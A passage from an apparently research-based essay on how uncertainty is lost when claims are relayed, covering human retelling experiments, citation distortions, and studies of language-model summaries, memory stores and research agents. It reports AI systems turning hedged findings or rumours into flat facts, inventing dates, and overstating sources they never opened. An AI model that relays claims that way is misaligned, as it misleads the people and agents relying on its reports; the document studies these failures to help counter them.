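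Graeber, Noy and Roth (2025), in *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information*, measured how much of each kind of information survives a single retelling. They recorded spoken forecasts, each about a minute long, about house prices in New York and revenue at Walmart, without naming the city or the retailer. Each forecast predicted either faster or slower growth, and each came in a reliable and an unreliable version. In some pairs, only the words expressing confidence differed, such as "definitely" and "possibly", or "I am highly confident" and "I am not at all confident". In others, the reliable speaker also talked fluently, cited respectable evidence and mentioned relevant credentials, while the unreliable speaker stumbled, cited poor sources and admitted having no credentials.

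In the main experiment, 540 Americans listened to two forecasts and recorded a voice message passing on each one. One in ten had a chance to win $20, with better odds the more closely their message's effect on listeners' beliefs matched the original's. Another 1,510 people then heard either an original or a retelling. They estimated what the forecaster had predicted and how reliable the prediction was, and gave their own expectations for prices and revenue.

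Two human coders and the language model GPT-4 each read transcripts of the retellings. Depending on the coder, 87 to 95 percent of the retellings included the prediction, but only 30 to 45 percent included any indication of how reliable it was, even counting a single "might".

The gap is wider in listeners' beliefs. Among people who heard the originals, switching from a low to a high forecast moved beliefs about the prediction by 1.37 standard deviations, and switching from an unreliable to a reliable version moved beliefs about reliability by 1.18. Among people who heard retellings, the same switches moved beliefs by 0.88 and 0.12. A single retelling lost about a third of the information about what the forecaster predicted and about 90 percent of the information about how far to trust it. Retellings that left out reliability account for only 30 to 50 percent of the difference between the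 two losses. The rest came from retellings that kept at least one sign of reliability but dropped others.

As in the hotel and restaurant experiments, retelling made unreliable forecasts seem more reliable and reliable ones seem less so. Only the first change is confidence laundering, though the second wastes good evidence. The two changes were similar in size and cancelled out, so the average forecast seemed as reliable after the retelling as before, and anyone who had compared only the averages would have found nothing wrong.

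Listeners knew whether they were hearing an original or a retelling, yet on average they did not trust retellings less, as if the person retelling could not have made a mistake. People who heard the originals changed their expectations twice as much after a reliable forecast as after an unreliable one, while people who heard retellings changed them by about the same amount in both cases. In a 2026 version of the paper, Graeber and colleagues report that retelling lost more than twice as much information about reliability as about the claim itself, across several ways of paying the speakers. They also report that retelling made later decisions substantially less efficient.

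The speakers were strangers to their listeners and spoke from memory after hearing two forecasts in a row. Colleagues who take notes might lose less of the doubt. But using numbers did not solve the problem. Graeber and colleagues got the same main results in a version where the forecaster gave both an estimate and a confidence level as percentages.

### Why people leave reliability out

Lack of room doesn't seem to fully explain why people left out reliability. The retellings were on average half as long as the originals, but the longest tenth were about as long as the originals, and fewer than 30 percent of these mentioned reliability. People who talked for longer mostly gave more of the forecaster's arguments.

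Graeber and colleagues also found little evidence that speakers left out reliability because they thought it unimportant, found it harder to put into words, or had forgotten it. When asked, speakers rated reliability as important as the prediction. When a new group earned equal and explicit rewards for passing on both, listeners still lost about 70 percent of the information about reliability and 30 percent of the information about the prediction. When speakers could choose which one to earn money for, most chose reliability and expected it to be easier. After recording their messages, speakers could still distinguish reliable from unreliable forecasts as well as people who had just heard the originals.

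The gap disappeared when text on the recording screen reminded speakers to pass on both the prediction and its reliability. Dubois and colleagues had also found that people are better at conveying and picking up certainty and uncertainty when something draws their attention to them. The speakers knew how reliable the forecast was and agreed that it mattered, but they didn't think of it while talking.

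Graeber and colleagues suggest that people retelling a claim might not think to mention its reliability, partly because they are seldom asked about it. In the British National Corpus, a large collection of everyday conversations, speakers who request information almost never ask how reliable it is, and only about a quarter of requests contain even an indirect hint. Answers to requests with a hint mention reliability substantially more often. This is only a correlation, but irrelevant cues that the researchers varied at random in an experiment had a similar effect.

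The other reason is that hedges are similar to one another. "Maybe" and "I'm quite sure" fit any subject, while an argument about building permits applies to one forecast. In the conversations, expressions of reliability were about 40 percent more similar to one another in meaning than expressions of content were. In the theory of memory Graeber and colleagues use, similar items interfere with one another, so a speaker is less likely to recall a particular "maybe" than a particular fact about building permits.

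### A friend of a friend

Retelling also changes who seems to have made a claim. People often credit a rumour to a well-placed person two steps away, as in "my friend's father, who's a cop, told me about a serial killer in town". In four studies by Altay, Claidière and Mercier (2020), 1,824 participants read a rumour and passed it on. Most credited it either to a credible friend of a friend or simply to "a friend".

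People who retold the rumours shortened the chain of sources. Someone whose friend had heard about a killer from another friend would say only that "a friend told me", leaving one person out. Altay and colleagues call this source shortening. It made the rumours seem more plausible and made people more willing to share them.

Source shortening lets a rumour pass through many people and still sound as if it came from someone close to the teller. Each retelling adds a person to the chain and the shortening removes one, so after ten retellings the cop still appears to be two steps away. A listener cannot tell from the wording how many relays there were, so they cannot do the arithmetic for chains of witnesses. A hearsay hedge can therefore survive retelling and still mislead. If the trade magazine in the supplier example was repeating a competitor's remark, an agent that writes "a trade magazine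 reports that the line is idle" has kept a source but made hearsay look like the magazine's own observation.

### Layering in the Iraq weapons assessments

Organisations lose doubts even when they pass judgements upwards in writing and review them at each level. In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment for policymakers, which stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. After the invasion of 2003, inspectors found no stockpiles. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence investigated the failure and concluded in July 2004 that, in a few significant instances, the Estimate suffered from "layering", in which analysts built new assessments on earlier judgements without carrying forward the uncertainties in them.

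The analysts mistakenly treated the previous conclusion as settled. The stock, scheduling and sales agents each reported 80 percent for the same reason. Johnson and Halpin had measured a milder form of this mistake in US Army soldiers almost thirty years before the Estimate.

The Estimate also lost qualifiers when it was shortened. In a 2014 study quoted by Graeber and colleagues, RAND, a research institute that often works for the US government, concluded that the executive summary left out several qualifiers from the full text, and that officials treated the conclusions as more definite as the draft moved up the chain of command. Layering and shortening call for different remedies. A careful summariser can keep the word "probably", but an analyst who builds on a probable claim has to calculate how its uncertainty affects the new conclusion.

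It is hard to know how much layering contributed to the failure. The Senate committee also faulted the collection of intelligence and a shared presumption that Iraq had active weapons programmes. Such a presumption leads analysts to read every doubtful item the same way, whereas Graeber's speakers had no stake in house prices and blurred both reliable and unreliable forecasts. The committee also had the benefit of hindsight. Inquiries examine estimates that turned out to be wrong, but analysts probably layer judgements in correct ones too.

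### How citation turned a hypothesis into a fact

Caveats can vanish even from a written claim with a citation, though any reader can look up the source, unlike with a rumour. The "4% rule", standard advice on how much of their savings retired people can spend each year, began as a finding in a 1994 paper. According to Graeber and colleagues, the paper's author warned that the data were unrepresentative and dangerous to extrapolate from, and later expressed surprise at how quickly people had dropped the caveats.

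In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, the neurologist Greenberg (2009) followed one claim through an entire medical literature. Beta amyloid is a protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. Many researchers believed that the muscle fibres of people with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, also produce it and that it injures the fibres. Greenberg collected the 242 English-language papers in PubMed that addressed this belief. These papers cited one another 675 times on the subject.

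He then treated each paper as a point and each citation as an arrow, and counted citation paths. If A cites B and B cites C, there are three paths: A to B, B to C, and A through B to C. Paths multiply quickly as a literature grows. By 2007, 636 supportive citations formed 220,553 supportive paths, while 21 critical citations formed 28.

These citation paths led to very little evidence. Four heavily cited papers contained data supporting the belief, but all four came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. Six other papers contained data that weakened or contradicted the belief. In three of those six, independent laboratories had examined 35 patients in total. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres. The four supporting papers received 94 percent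 of the citations to all ten. Two of the six neglected papers came from the same laboratory as the supporting ones, so citing authors seem to have avoided the results rather than the people who reported them.

Greenberg gave names to several ways in which citation can mislead:

- amplification is the growth of a belief through citations to papers that contain no data on it, such as reviews;
- a dead-end citation leads to a paper with nothing in it about the claim;
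- citation transmutation is the conversion of a hypothesis into a fact through citation alone;
- citation diversion is the citing of a paper for something other than what it means.

Most of the apparent support for claims in this literature came from amplification. Four review papers by one research group were on 95 percent of all citation paths. A reader who checked a claim against one of these reviews would have found it there, with a respectable list of references, and might have counted the review as further support. That reader would have counted one source twice, an error that was spread over hundreds of papers.

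Transmutation is de-hedging a claim while citing the source that hedged it. One part of the belief was that beta amyloid builds up early, before other damage appears. One paper had said only that certain deposits "may represent early changes". Another paper cited it while stating as fact that the deposits precede vacuolization, the formation of small cavities in the fibres. Greenberg found 27 papers that stated this idea as a hypothesis, a likelihood or a fact, with 37 supporting citations, nine of which were dead ends, meaning that the cited paper did not address the idea.

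In the clearest case of diversion, a laboratory tested five patients and found neither beta amyloid nor its precursor protein in three, and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited this as confirmation of the belief. Within ten years, those three citations had led to 7,848 supportive citation paths.

The belief also helped people raise money. Greenberg requested 27 research proposals that the US National Institutes of Health had funded, and received nine. Eight contained biased citation or invention, his term for transmutation, dead ends and similar distortions. In one, the applicants justified their project by stating that the build-up is an early event. They cited one paper that offered this as a hypothesis and another that called it likely based on the first.

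Greenberg studied a single claim, so his figures don't show how common such distortions are. Judging what a sentence claims also takes interpretation, and a second investigator checked only 17 percent of the papers, though these included all those with data. The path counts are the most striking figures but the least informative, because one well-placed review can multiply them by thousands. The 94 percent figure is more reliable, and it shows that readers who followed the citations would mostly have reached favourable data and had little reason to suspect that any other data existed.

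### Two numbers about irrigation

In *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* (2025), Puy, Linga and colleagues applied Greenberg's method to a much larger literature. Writers on food and water often state that irrigation produces 40 percent of the world's crops and accounts for 70 percent of freshwater withdrawals. Puy and colleagues traced these figures through 3,693 documents from 1966 to 2024. Only about 1.5 percent of the documents cited in support of them contained original data.

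About 80 percent of the citation paths for the crop figure ended without data. About half of these ended in a document that did not contain the number, and the rest in one that gave the number with neither data nor a source. For the water figure, about 60 percent of paths ended without data, split roughly evenly between the same two kinds of document. The true shares could be higher, because another 11 percent of paths ended in documents that the researchers could not obtain. Some paths ended in a 2014 United Nations report on water and energy, which authors cited directly at least six times for the 40 percent figure, although the report does not contain it.

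The most cited source, the UN database Aquastat, has limited data. Its figures on irrigated grain cover 47 countries, none of them in Europe or the Americas, and it has carried most of the values forward unchanged since 1995. The earliest source that Puy and colleagues found for the 40 percent figure was a forecast from the 1970s, in which the Soviet hydrologist L'vovich estimated that 40 percent of the grain supply in 2000 would have to come from irrigation. Other authors cited the forecast only once, so it probably did little to spread the number. Still, the same 40 percent has been presented both as a forecast about grain and as a measurement of all crops.

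Authors also changed how certain figures sounded, without new data. On 9 percent of the paths, they made an uncertain figure exact, as when "40–45%" became "40%" or "approximately 70%" became "70%". They did the reverse almost as often, on about 8 percent of the paths.

Whether this is evidence that hedges come and go at random depends on how many statements carried a hedge in the first place. If 30 percent of the paths started from a qualified figure, the 9 percent would mean that authors removed nearly a third of the qualifications they met, while the 8 percent would mean that they added one to about a ninth of the flat statements. "Approximately" is also a weak hedge on a round number, and losing it matters less than losing "may" from a medical hypothesis.

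Some authors changed what the claim was about, an error called semantic drift, as well as its strength. They cited the 70 percent figure for water withdrawal when the source gave it for water consumption, or vice versa. Withdrawal includes water that flows back to rivers and aquifers, while consumption does not. A region that withdraws 70 percent of its water for farming may therefore have plenty left for its towns, while one that consumes 70 percent may have little to spare.

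Using the available datasets and models, Puy and colleagues also estimated that irrigation could account for 18 to 50 percent of wheat and maize production, with 80 percent of their simulations below 40 percent. For water, the range was 45 to 90 percent, with 95 percent of the simulations between 70 and 85 percent. The familiar crop figure is therefore probably too high and the water figure may be slightly too low, although Puy and colleagues consider even their own ranges too narrow.

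A widely used computer model of the land surface also depends on the water figure, which it uses to calculate how wet the soil should be. The model's input is just the number 70, without any caution an author attached to it.

### Why readers rarely catch the error

*Significance and implications of accurate and proper citations in clinical research studies* (Ngatuvai, Autrey and colleagues, 2021) reports that about 20 to 26 percent of citations in the biomedical literature are inaccurate. It also mentions a survey in which only 4 percent of published scientists regularly checked the citations in articles they read. Some authors also cite sources they haven't read. According to *Micropublications* (Clark, Ciccarese and Goble, 2014), Simkin and Roychowdhury found that most of the citations in their sample were copied from other papers' reference lists.

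People can cite a paper as support for a claim that it explicitly refutes. The Hawthorne effect is the idea that people change their behaviour when they know somebody is observing them. Letrud and Hernes (2019), in *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking*, chose three papers that argued against the effect and read 613 articles that cited them. Of these articles, 468 affirmed the effect, 105 were neutral and 40 rejected it. In total, 404 articles cited the critique as though it supported the effect.

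Letrud and Hernes suspect that many authors had not read or understood what they cited. They also note that their count would usually miss researchers whom the critique persuaded, because those researchers would stop mentioning the Hawthorne effect. Other scientists therefore learn little from these researchers' change of mind. The same could happen in a pipeline if an agent checks the supplier's status, finds that the part is still in production and leaves this out of its report. The old record would stay in memory with nothing to contradict it.

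### Which causes apply to language models

Brevity applies most directly to chains of AI agents, because many pipelines pass on only very short summaries. The human results suggest that allowing longer summaries may not help on its own, because people with time to spare used it to add more content.

The habit of attending to a claim's content and not its reliability probably carries over to AI agents too. People typically ask a summariser for the key facts without mentioning reliability, as in their everyday requests. Language models also learn to write from human text, including reviews and news stories whose authors had already dropped the hedges. *Lost Before Translation*, a set of five studies of AI systems relaying text to one another, reports that hedges and attributions disappear while texts converge on moderate confidence, much as forecasts did among Graeber's listeners.

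Unlike a person retelling a forecast from memory, a model usually has the source text in its input while it writes a summary, so it doesn't need to recall whether the forecaster said "possibly". This advantage is limited, because Graeber's speakers left out the forecast's reliability even though they could recall it when asked. And once a memory store has discarded the original sentence, the "possibly" can't be recovered from it by asking later.

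People seem to lose doubt in retelling even when they have no motive to exaggerate. Graeber's speakers were paid to retell faithfully and lost the doubt anyway. Greenberg argues that researchers gain publications and funding by joining an accepted belief. An AI summariser has no career to advance, but it may still drop the doubt, and training could give it something similar to a motive if the people or programs that grade its answers prefer confident ones.

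Reputation can make people more careful as well as less. Somebody who repeats a false rumour may damage their reputation, so they have a reason to add "not sure if this is true". Starbird and colleagues (2016) identified phrases and patterns that Twitter users used to express uncertainty about rumours during crises. A summariser that turns "may have stopped" into "stopped" has no reputation to lose with the planner that reads the record a week later. Unless its training or instructions reward caution, it lacks one of the human reasons for expressing doubt.

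## How summaries and memory remove hedges

In the supplier example, each rewrite removed one hedge. Researchers have measured how often language models do this in a single rewrite, first in summaries and more recently in the memory products that agents use.

### Why compression removes hedges

Developers tune a memory system to store few words, respond quickly and retrieve the right record. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, points out that all of these goals reward cutting words that don't carry the answer, and hedges are such words. Suppose a developer tests a memory store by asking, "Is the supplier still making the part?" The record "Supplier stopped production" leads to the same answer as "One trade report suggests the supplier may have stopped making the part", in three words instead of twelve. A test that marks only the answer will favour the record without the hedges.

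Memory search doesn't rank hedged records higher either. Many memory stores find records by converting each text to a list of numbers, called an embedding, and comparing the lists. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon used a small embedding model to measure the similarity between "Alice's clearance is admin" and other versions of the claim. A version with "probably" scored 0.91 and a confident paraphrase scored 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match. A simple classifier could still separate hedged sentences from unhedged ones by their embeddings, so the embeddings did contain information about hedging. But hedging hardly affected the similarity score, which determines what the agent gets back.

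Models delete more hedges when they have less room. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon had two Claude models compress notes in which a bracketed remark gave a claim's source and marked the claim as doubtful. When Claude Haiku 4.5 had to fit eight notes into 25 words, a separate reader could still tell in 21 percent of cases that the claim was doubtful. In 28 percent the claim appeared as plain fact, and in about half it was missing. Losing the whole claim is usually safer than storing it as fact, because an agent that finds no record can ask. Across the two tightest limits, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept the doubt in 41 percent of its records, compared with 14 percent for Haiku.

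These limits are severe, allowing at most about three words per note. In an earlier version of the experiment, the models had one or two sentences to store a single short note, and they lost nothing. The stored versions averaged 90 characters, compared with 60 for the originals. Developers can therefore avoid some of the loss by allowing longer records, but models also change the certainty of a text when they have plenty of room.

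### Summaries that broaden scientific findings

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts. The originals were 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. The researchers looked for three ways a summary can broaden a conclusion. It can drop the limits on whom a finding applies to, so that a result about the patients in one trial becomes a result about patients in general. It can change the past tense to the present, so that a description of what happened in one study reads as a general claim. It can also turn a finding into a recommendation.

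One abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" premature atrial contractions, a kind of extra heartbeat, than avoiding caffeine. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that the results "suggest" that coffee "does not significantly increase" these contractions.

The table shows how often four of the newer models' summaries of 100 medical abstracts added a broad conclusion that the original lacked. In the second column, the request also included an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

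| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 61% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 8% |

Asking for accuracy backfired for every model in the table except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people thinking of a pink elephant when told not to, but they did not test that explanation. Newer models were often worse than older ones. With a plain request on the same abstracts, the number of texts with a broad conclusion rose by 14 with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 30 with GPT-4 Turbo and 45 with ChatGPT-4o, but by only 21 with ChatGPT-4.5.

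Human experts had already summarised the 100 full articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors, and the conclusions in their summaries were not significantly broader than those in the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek than in the experts' summaries. But the experts were writing for other experts, and a university press office might have exaggerated more.

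Most of these changes are semantic drift, because they alter what a claim covers. The broadened claims often kept a "suggests" or a "may", as in the coffee example, so counting hedging words would often miss the change. A doctor who read them could still become too confident about treating patients unlike those in the trial.

### Changes in certainty

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured certainty itself. Five models rewrote 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports, one sentence at a time. They either paraphrased the sentence or adapted it for a newspaper (the findings) or a patient (the radiology reports). Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged whether the original or the rewrite sounded more certain, without knowing which was which. People often disagree about such comparisons. In a check on 240 pairs, GPT-5.4 mini's judgements correlated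 with the average human opinion at 0.47, while a typical person's correlated at 0.34.

Even when the models only had to paraphrase a scientific finding, they changed its certainty in 38 percent of cases (GPT-5.4 nano) to 64 percent (Llama 3.3 70B). They changed it in 44 to 75 percent of newspaper versions, but in only 12 to 38 percent of the radiology sentences. Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, but Llama raised and lowered the certainty of scientific findings about equally often, and it lowered the certainty of radiology sentences more often than it raised it.

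Like Graeber's speakers, the models tended to make tentative findings firmer and firm findings more tentative. Some of this is unavoidable, because a very tentative sentence has little room to become more so. But the two changes cancelled out among Graeber's speakers and not among the models. Four of the five models raised the certainty of 50 to 75 percent of the most tentative findings, while the models lowered the certainty of only 20 to 50 percent of the firmest ones.

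Larger models from the same companies did not reliably do better. When rewriting findings for a newspaper, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56 percent and raised it in 32 percent. Gemini 3.5 Flash changed 70 percent and raised 50 percent. GPT-5.4 changed 46 percent but raised only 15 percent, so it mostly made findings sound more cautious. But when it paraphrased radiology sentences, it raised the certainty of 16 percent and lowered that of only 3 percent.

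Belem and colleagues also had the five original models summarise or rewrite whole texts. In academic abstracts, the models changed the certainty of 15 to 25 percent of claims, a smaller share than in the sentence tests, but they raised it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. This task may be closer to what a summariser does in a pipeline, though the measurement is less reliable because the researchers have not validated the method for whole texts against human judgements.

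### Why models change certainty without a length limit

Belem and colleagues tested several explanations. Shortening accounts for only part of the effect, which remained when they compared rewrites of matching length. A model's own opinion of a claim also seems to matter little, because whether the model supported or opposed a finding had almost no relation to whether its rewrite made the finding sound more or less certain.

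Random variation in the models' wording doesn't explain the changes either. At a setting called temperature 0, a model always picks the most probable next word. Certainty changed more often at this setting than at the usual one, and most of the additional changes were increases. Peters and Chin-Yee had found the reverse for the breadth of claims. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76 percent lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7. A developer who lowers the temperature to make summaries more faithful might therefore get fewer overly broad claims but more claims stated with too much certainty.

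Models may have learned the habits of particular kinds of writing. In the newspaper versions, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 used openings such as "Scientists have" and verbs such as "discovered", which present a result as established. Journalists do this too, but in their published versions they changed the certainty of the findings in only 24 percent of cases. The comparison is loose because the journalists also had other information and aims.

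Training on human ratings may be another cause. Belem and colleagues cite earlier research on question answering in which models began to prefer confident wording after such training, and human raters marked down expressions of uncertainty. Nobody has shown that this training causes the changes in rewriting. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that language models rated scientific conclusions and generic claims more highly than either laypeople or experts did, which may also contribute.

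Instructions helped somewhat. When Belem and colleagues told the models to preserve meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original certainty, the share of newspaper rewrites with changed certainty fell from 64 to 42 percent. The instruction about certainty also made increases and decreases in certainty roughly equal. These changes mostly cancel out across many summaries, but a planner that relies on a single summary may still get the wrong level of certainty.

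### Research agents that don't open their sources

A research agent that searches the web and writes a report can also omit a caveat because it never saw the caveat. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) extracted the main conclusions from such reports. For each conclusion, one model searched the cited documents for support and another searched for evidence that limited or contradicted it. A third model scored how far the conclusion overstated the evidence, from 1 (not at all) to 5.

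On 65 research questions, 27 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions scored 3 or more, which the researchers consider materially misleading, compared with 52 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93 percent for Gemini Deep Research. Some reports combined separate findings into a conclusion that no source had tested. Others used phrases such as "definitively proves". These percentages may be too high, because a person who scored a sample of 73 conclusions agreed with only 62 percent of the grading model's scores of 3 or more.

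GPT-5.6 Luna had opened only 19 percent of the pages it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 only 2 percent. Luna worked mostly from extracts in the search results, which had a median length of 585 characters. Singha Roy and colleagues had both agents write their reports again with the full text of the cited documents, with instructions to match each claim to its evidence, or with both. The table shows the share of conclusions that scored 3 or more.

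| What the agent had | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Neither change helped Luna much by itself, but together they more than halved the problem for both agents. An instruction to respect caveats helps little if the agent has only seen extracts without them. In the supplier pipeline, the trade report might explain in its last paragraph that its informant left the company a year ago. If the search tool returned only the opening lines, the search agent would omit this fact however carefully it wrote.

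### What memory products store

Memory products usually prompt a language model to pick out facts, which can remove a claim's source as well as any doubts about it. Kwon used a typical instruction in one experiment, asking the model for "durable facts" that "a later agent can rely on". A rumour fits that description only if the model rewrites it.

In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon gave mem0 and LangMem five remarks about a fictional employee. One was an aside in a chatty message: "Alice made admin last Friday, anyway talk soon." mem0 stored this as "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026", and LangMem stored it as "Alice was promoted to admin last week." Both products turned all five remarks into flat statements. The word-for-word store kept the messages as written.

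Kwon then changed the language model that extracts facts for mem0. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o mini, four of the five records contained no sign of uncertainty. With Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, all five were flat statements. Kwon concludes that rewriting conversation into facts removes the uncertainty, whichever model does it.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. None of the five remarks contains a "maybe" or a "reportedly", and one begins "Just confirming", so even an exact copy would contain no sign of uncertainty. The products mainly removed the information that a user had mentioned the promotion in passing, and GPT-4o mini kept even that in three of its five records, with wording such as "a user noted".

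*FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) reports a better test, in which the original remarks were explicitly hedged. An unmodified copy of mem0, using Claude Haiku 4.5, received ten pieces of hearsay. It stored nothing for two of them, and an automatic checker flagged five of the other eight records. From "Rumor has it Alice now has admin access after the reorg", mem0 made a record of a promotion "around late July or early August 2026". The record stated the rumour as fact and added a date that was not in the original. mem0 often converts words such as "yesterday" to calendar dates, which is helpful when the original gives a time, but an invented date is harmful because it makes a rumour look like a personnel record.

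With only eight records, the true rate for hearsay like this could plausibly be anywhere from 31 to 86 percent. The checker also wrongly flagged one of five records that mem0 had made from firm, well-sourced statements.

Zep, a memory service that stores facts as a graph and updates them when new information arrives, handled "probably" much better than hearsay. Kwon tested it with 12 fictional people. When a message said that someone was "probably an admin", Zep never stored this as an unhedged fact. When a message began "rumor has it", Zep stored the rumored promotion as an unhedged fact in 11 of 12 cases. When a message attributed the claim to somebody, Zep dropped the attribution all 12 times. Zep also kept the original messages, but an agent would need a reason to doubt the unhedged version before looking them up. This weakness matters more because receiving agents also tend to ignore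 hearsay hedges.

*Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) found that ordinary summaries and memory notes can also drop a mark showing that a claim is unverified, and that losing the mark changes later decisions.

### When a stored fact goes out of date

A record can become too confident without any further rewriting, because the world changes. Kwon tested this with invented conversations in which somebody mentions early on that Alice has become an administrator. The conversation then moves to other subjects. Alice later drops to "viewer", the lowest of four access levels.

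In one version, the conversation includes the correction that Alice is now a viewer. In the other, Alice loses the role outside the conversation, so the change never reaches the memory product. Kwon gave four conversations of each kind to mem0 and LangMem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then used the stored records to decide four access requests per conversation, for 16 decisions per product and version.

When the conversation included the correction, both products updated their records. In one record, mem0 noted that Alice's promotion "was rolled back the same day it was granted". Claude wrongly granted none of the 16 requests with either product's records. Without the correction, mem0 stored the promotion as a plain fact, dated it "around June 19, 2026" and added that Alice was now releasing software for the team. Claude then wrongly granted 11 of the 16 requests with mem0's records and 12 with LangMem's.

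The experiment shows the danger of relying on a stored record to make decisions, but it doesn't show that rewriting the conversation caused the wrong decisions. No memory product can record a change that nobody reported to it. A word-for-word copy of the conversation would also have been out of date, though Kwon didn't test one.

The mem0 record included an approximate date that a careful agent could use, although Kwon writes that the stored fact carries no trace of its age. LangMem's record was worse because it said Alice was promoted "last week", and someone reading it a year later could not tell from that wording which week it was.

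The date matters because a claim about the present becomes less reliable as it ages. Suppose one administrator in twenty loses the role each month and nobody regains it. A record that was correct when stored has a 95 percent chance of still being correct after one month, but only a 54 percent chance after a year (0.95¹² ≈ 0.54). "Alice is an administrator" therefore needs a stronger hedge each month, even though the record hasn't changed, while "Alice was promoted in June" stays true.

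A stored conclusion can also discourage agents from collecting the evidence that would correct it. *Belief Memory* (2026) gives the example of a record that a software service failed ("API X failed"). An agent that reads this is less likely to try the service again and find out that it has recovered. Similarly, a planner that has switched suppliers has little reason to call the old one.

### How common the problem is

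Nobody has published a rate for how often deployed memory systems drop hedges. The closest evidence is a set of records that Kwon labelled by hand for *FACTWASH*. Kwon chose email threads from Enron, the collapsed American energy company, that contained quoted or forwarded text. A language model with a typical memory prompt turned them into 1,415 records. An automatic checker then flagged 406 for possible lost qualifications, and Kwon sampled both the flagged and the unflagged records.

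Kwon labelled 101 records by whether each would mislead a later reader. Kwon saw only the source and the record, not the checker's result. Of the 94 usable labels, 29 were "bad", and Kwon then sorted these by what had gone wrong. Only 2 of the 29, or 7 percent, had lost a hedge, a source, a negation or a limit on scope. The other 27 contained claims that were wrong, invented or inferred. For example, one record stated that "Lynn works with Steve in logistics", when the email had only asked them both whether logistics could build a report.

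In an earlier set of records, drawn from conversations that Kwon had constructed to contain hearsay, 11 of the 20 bad records (55 percent) had lost a hedge or something similar. Both percentages are shares of the bad records, but *Explicit, Not Longer* describes them as shares of all records, which makes the problem look much larger. Two of the 94 usable email records is only about 2 percent.

The difference between the two sources is probably real, since a summariser can't remove hearsay hedges from emails that contain few of them. Its size is much less certain. Kwon wrote the checker and was the only labeller, and when Kwon relabelled 40 records, only 28 got the same label. Kwon also labelled every record in the conversational set but only a sample of the emails.

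The checker flagged lost qualifications in 29 percent of the records from the emails, but Kwon judged only about a third of the flagged records in the sample to be misleading, mainly because the missing words had qualified claims that nobody disputed. A developer should therefore first find out how much hearsay a memory store will receive. A store for minutes of formal decisions may need little protection, while one that records what colleagues tell each other about suppliers probably needs a lot.

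All of these tests of commercial memory products come from Kwon, an independent researcher, and most are about invented employees and their access rights. Another group would have to repeat the tests with real users' records to show how often the problem occurs.

*SciZoom* (2026) provides indirect evidence that language models remove hedges. It reports that hedging words in the abstracts of machine-learning papers fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words after language models came into use. The drop may have come from authors letting models polish their abstracts, or from a change in fashion among authors who write their own.

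## What changes over many handoffs

If five summarisers work in a row and each keeps a hedge four times out of five, the hedge reaches the end only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). This assumes every agent is equally likely to drop it. In a real chain, later agents might lose less than earlier ones, because less is left to lose, or they might correct earlier mistakes. Researchers have tested this by passing texts through chains of language models, some of them 100 steps long.

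### Where repeated rewriting leads

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) adapted the method psychologists use to study rumours. The first model in a chain received a text written by a person and an instruction to rephrase it without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it for a new text, or continue it. Each later model received the same instruction and only the previous model's output. The researchers ran 20 texts through chains of 50 steps, using six models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B.

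At each step they measured how toxic, positive, difficult and long the text was. They didn't measure certainty, but their way of working out where a chain is heading would apply to certainty too. They fitted a straight line that predicts a text's final score, x₅₀, from its initial score, x₀:

x₅₀ = I + s x₀.

If s lies between −1 and 1, repeatedly sending the text through the chain brings its score ever closer to I/(1 − s), wherever it started. Perez and colleagues call this value an attractor and 1 − s its strength. Every text ends at the attractor when s is 0, but the texts largely keep their initial differences when s is close to 1. The formula for a yes/no claim relayed by unreliable agents has the same form, with an attractor of one half.

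Suppose we scored the certainty of texts from 0 to 100 and found that I = 48 and s = 0.2. The attractor would be 60. A very tentative text that began at 20 would end at 52, which is confidence laundering. A confident text with good evidence that began at 90 would end at 66, so it would sound less certain than its evidence justified.

Perez and colleagues found an attractor for every combination of model, instruction and measure. The pull was weakest when models had to rephrase the text and strongest when they had to continue it, so a narrow task preserves the original better than an open one. The first step was often a poor guide to the end of the chain. When the models took inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B's output was less toxic than Llama 3 8B's at first but much more toxic after nine steps. A single attractor is a simplification, because both Llama 3 models' positivity scores gathered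 around two values, which a straight-line fit can't represent.

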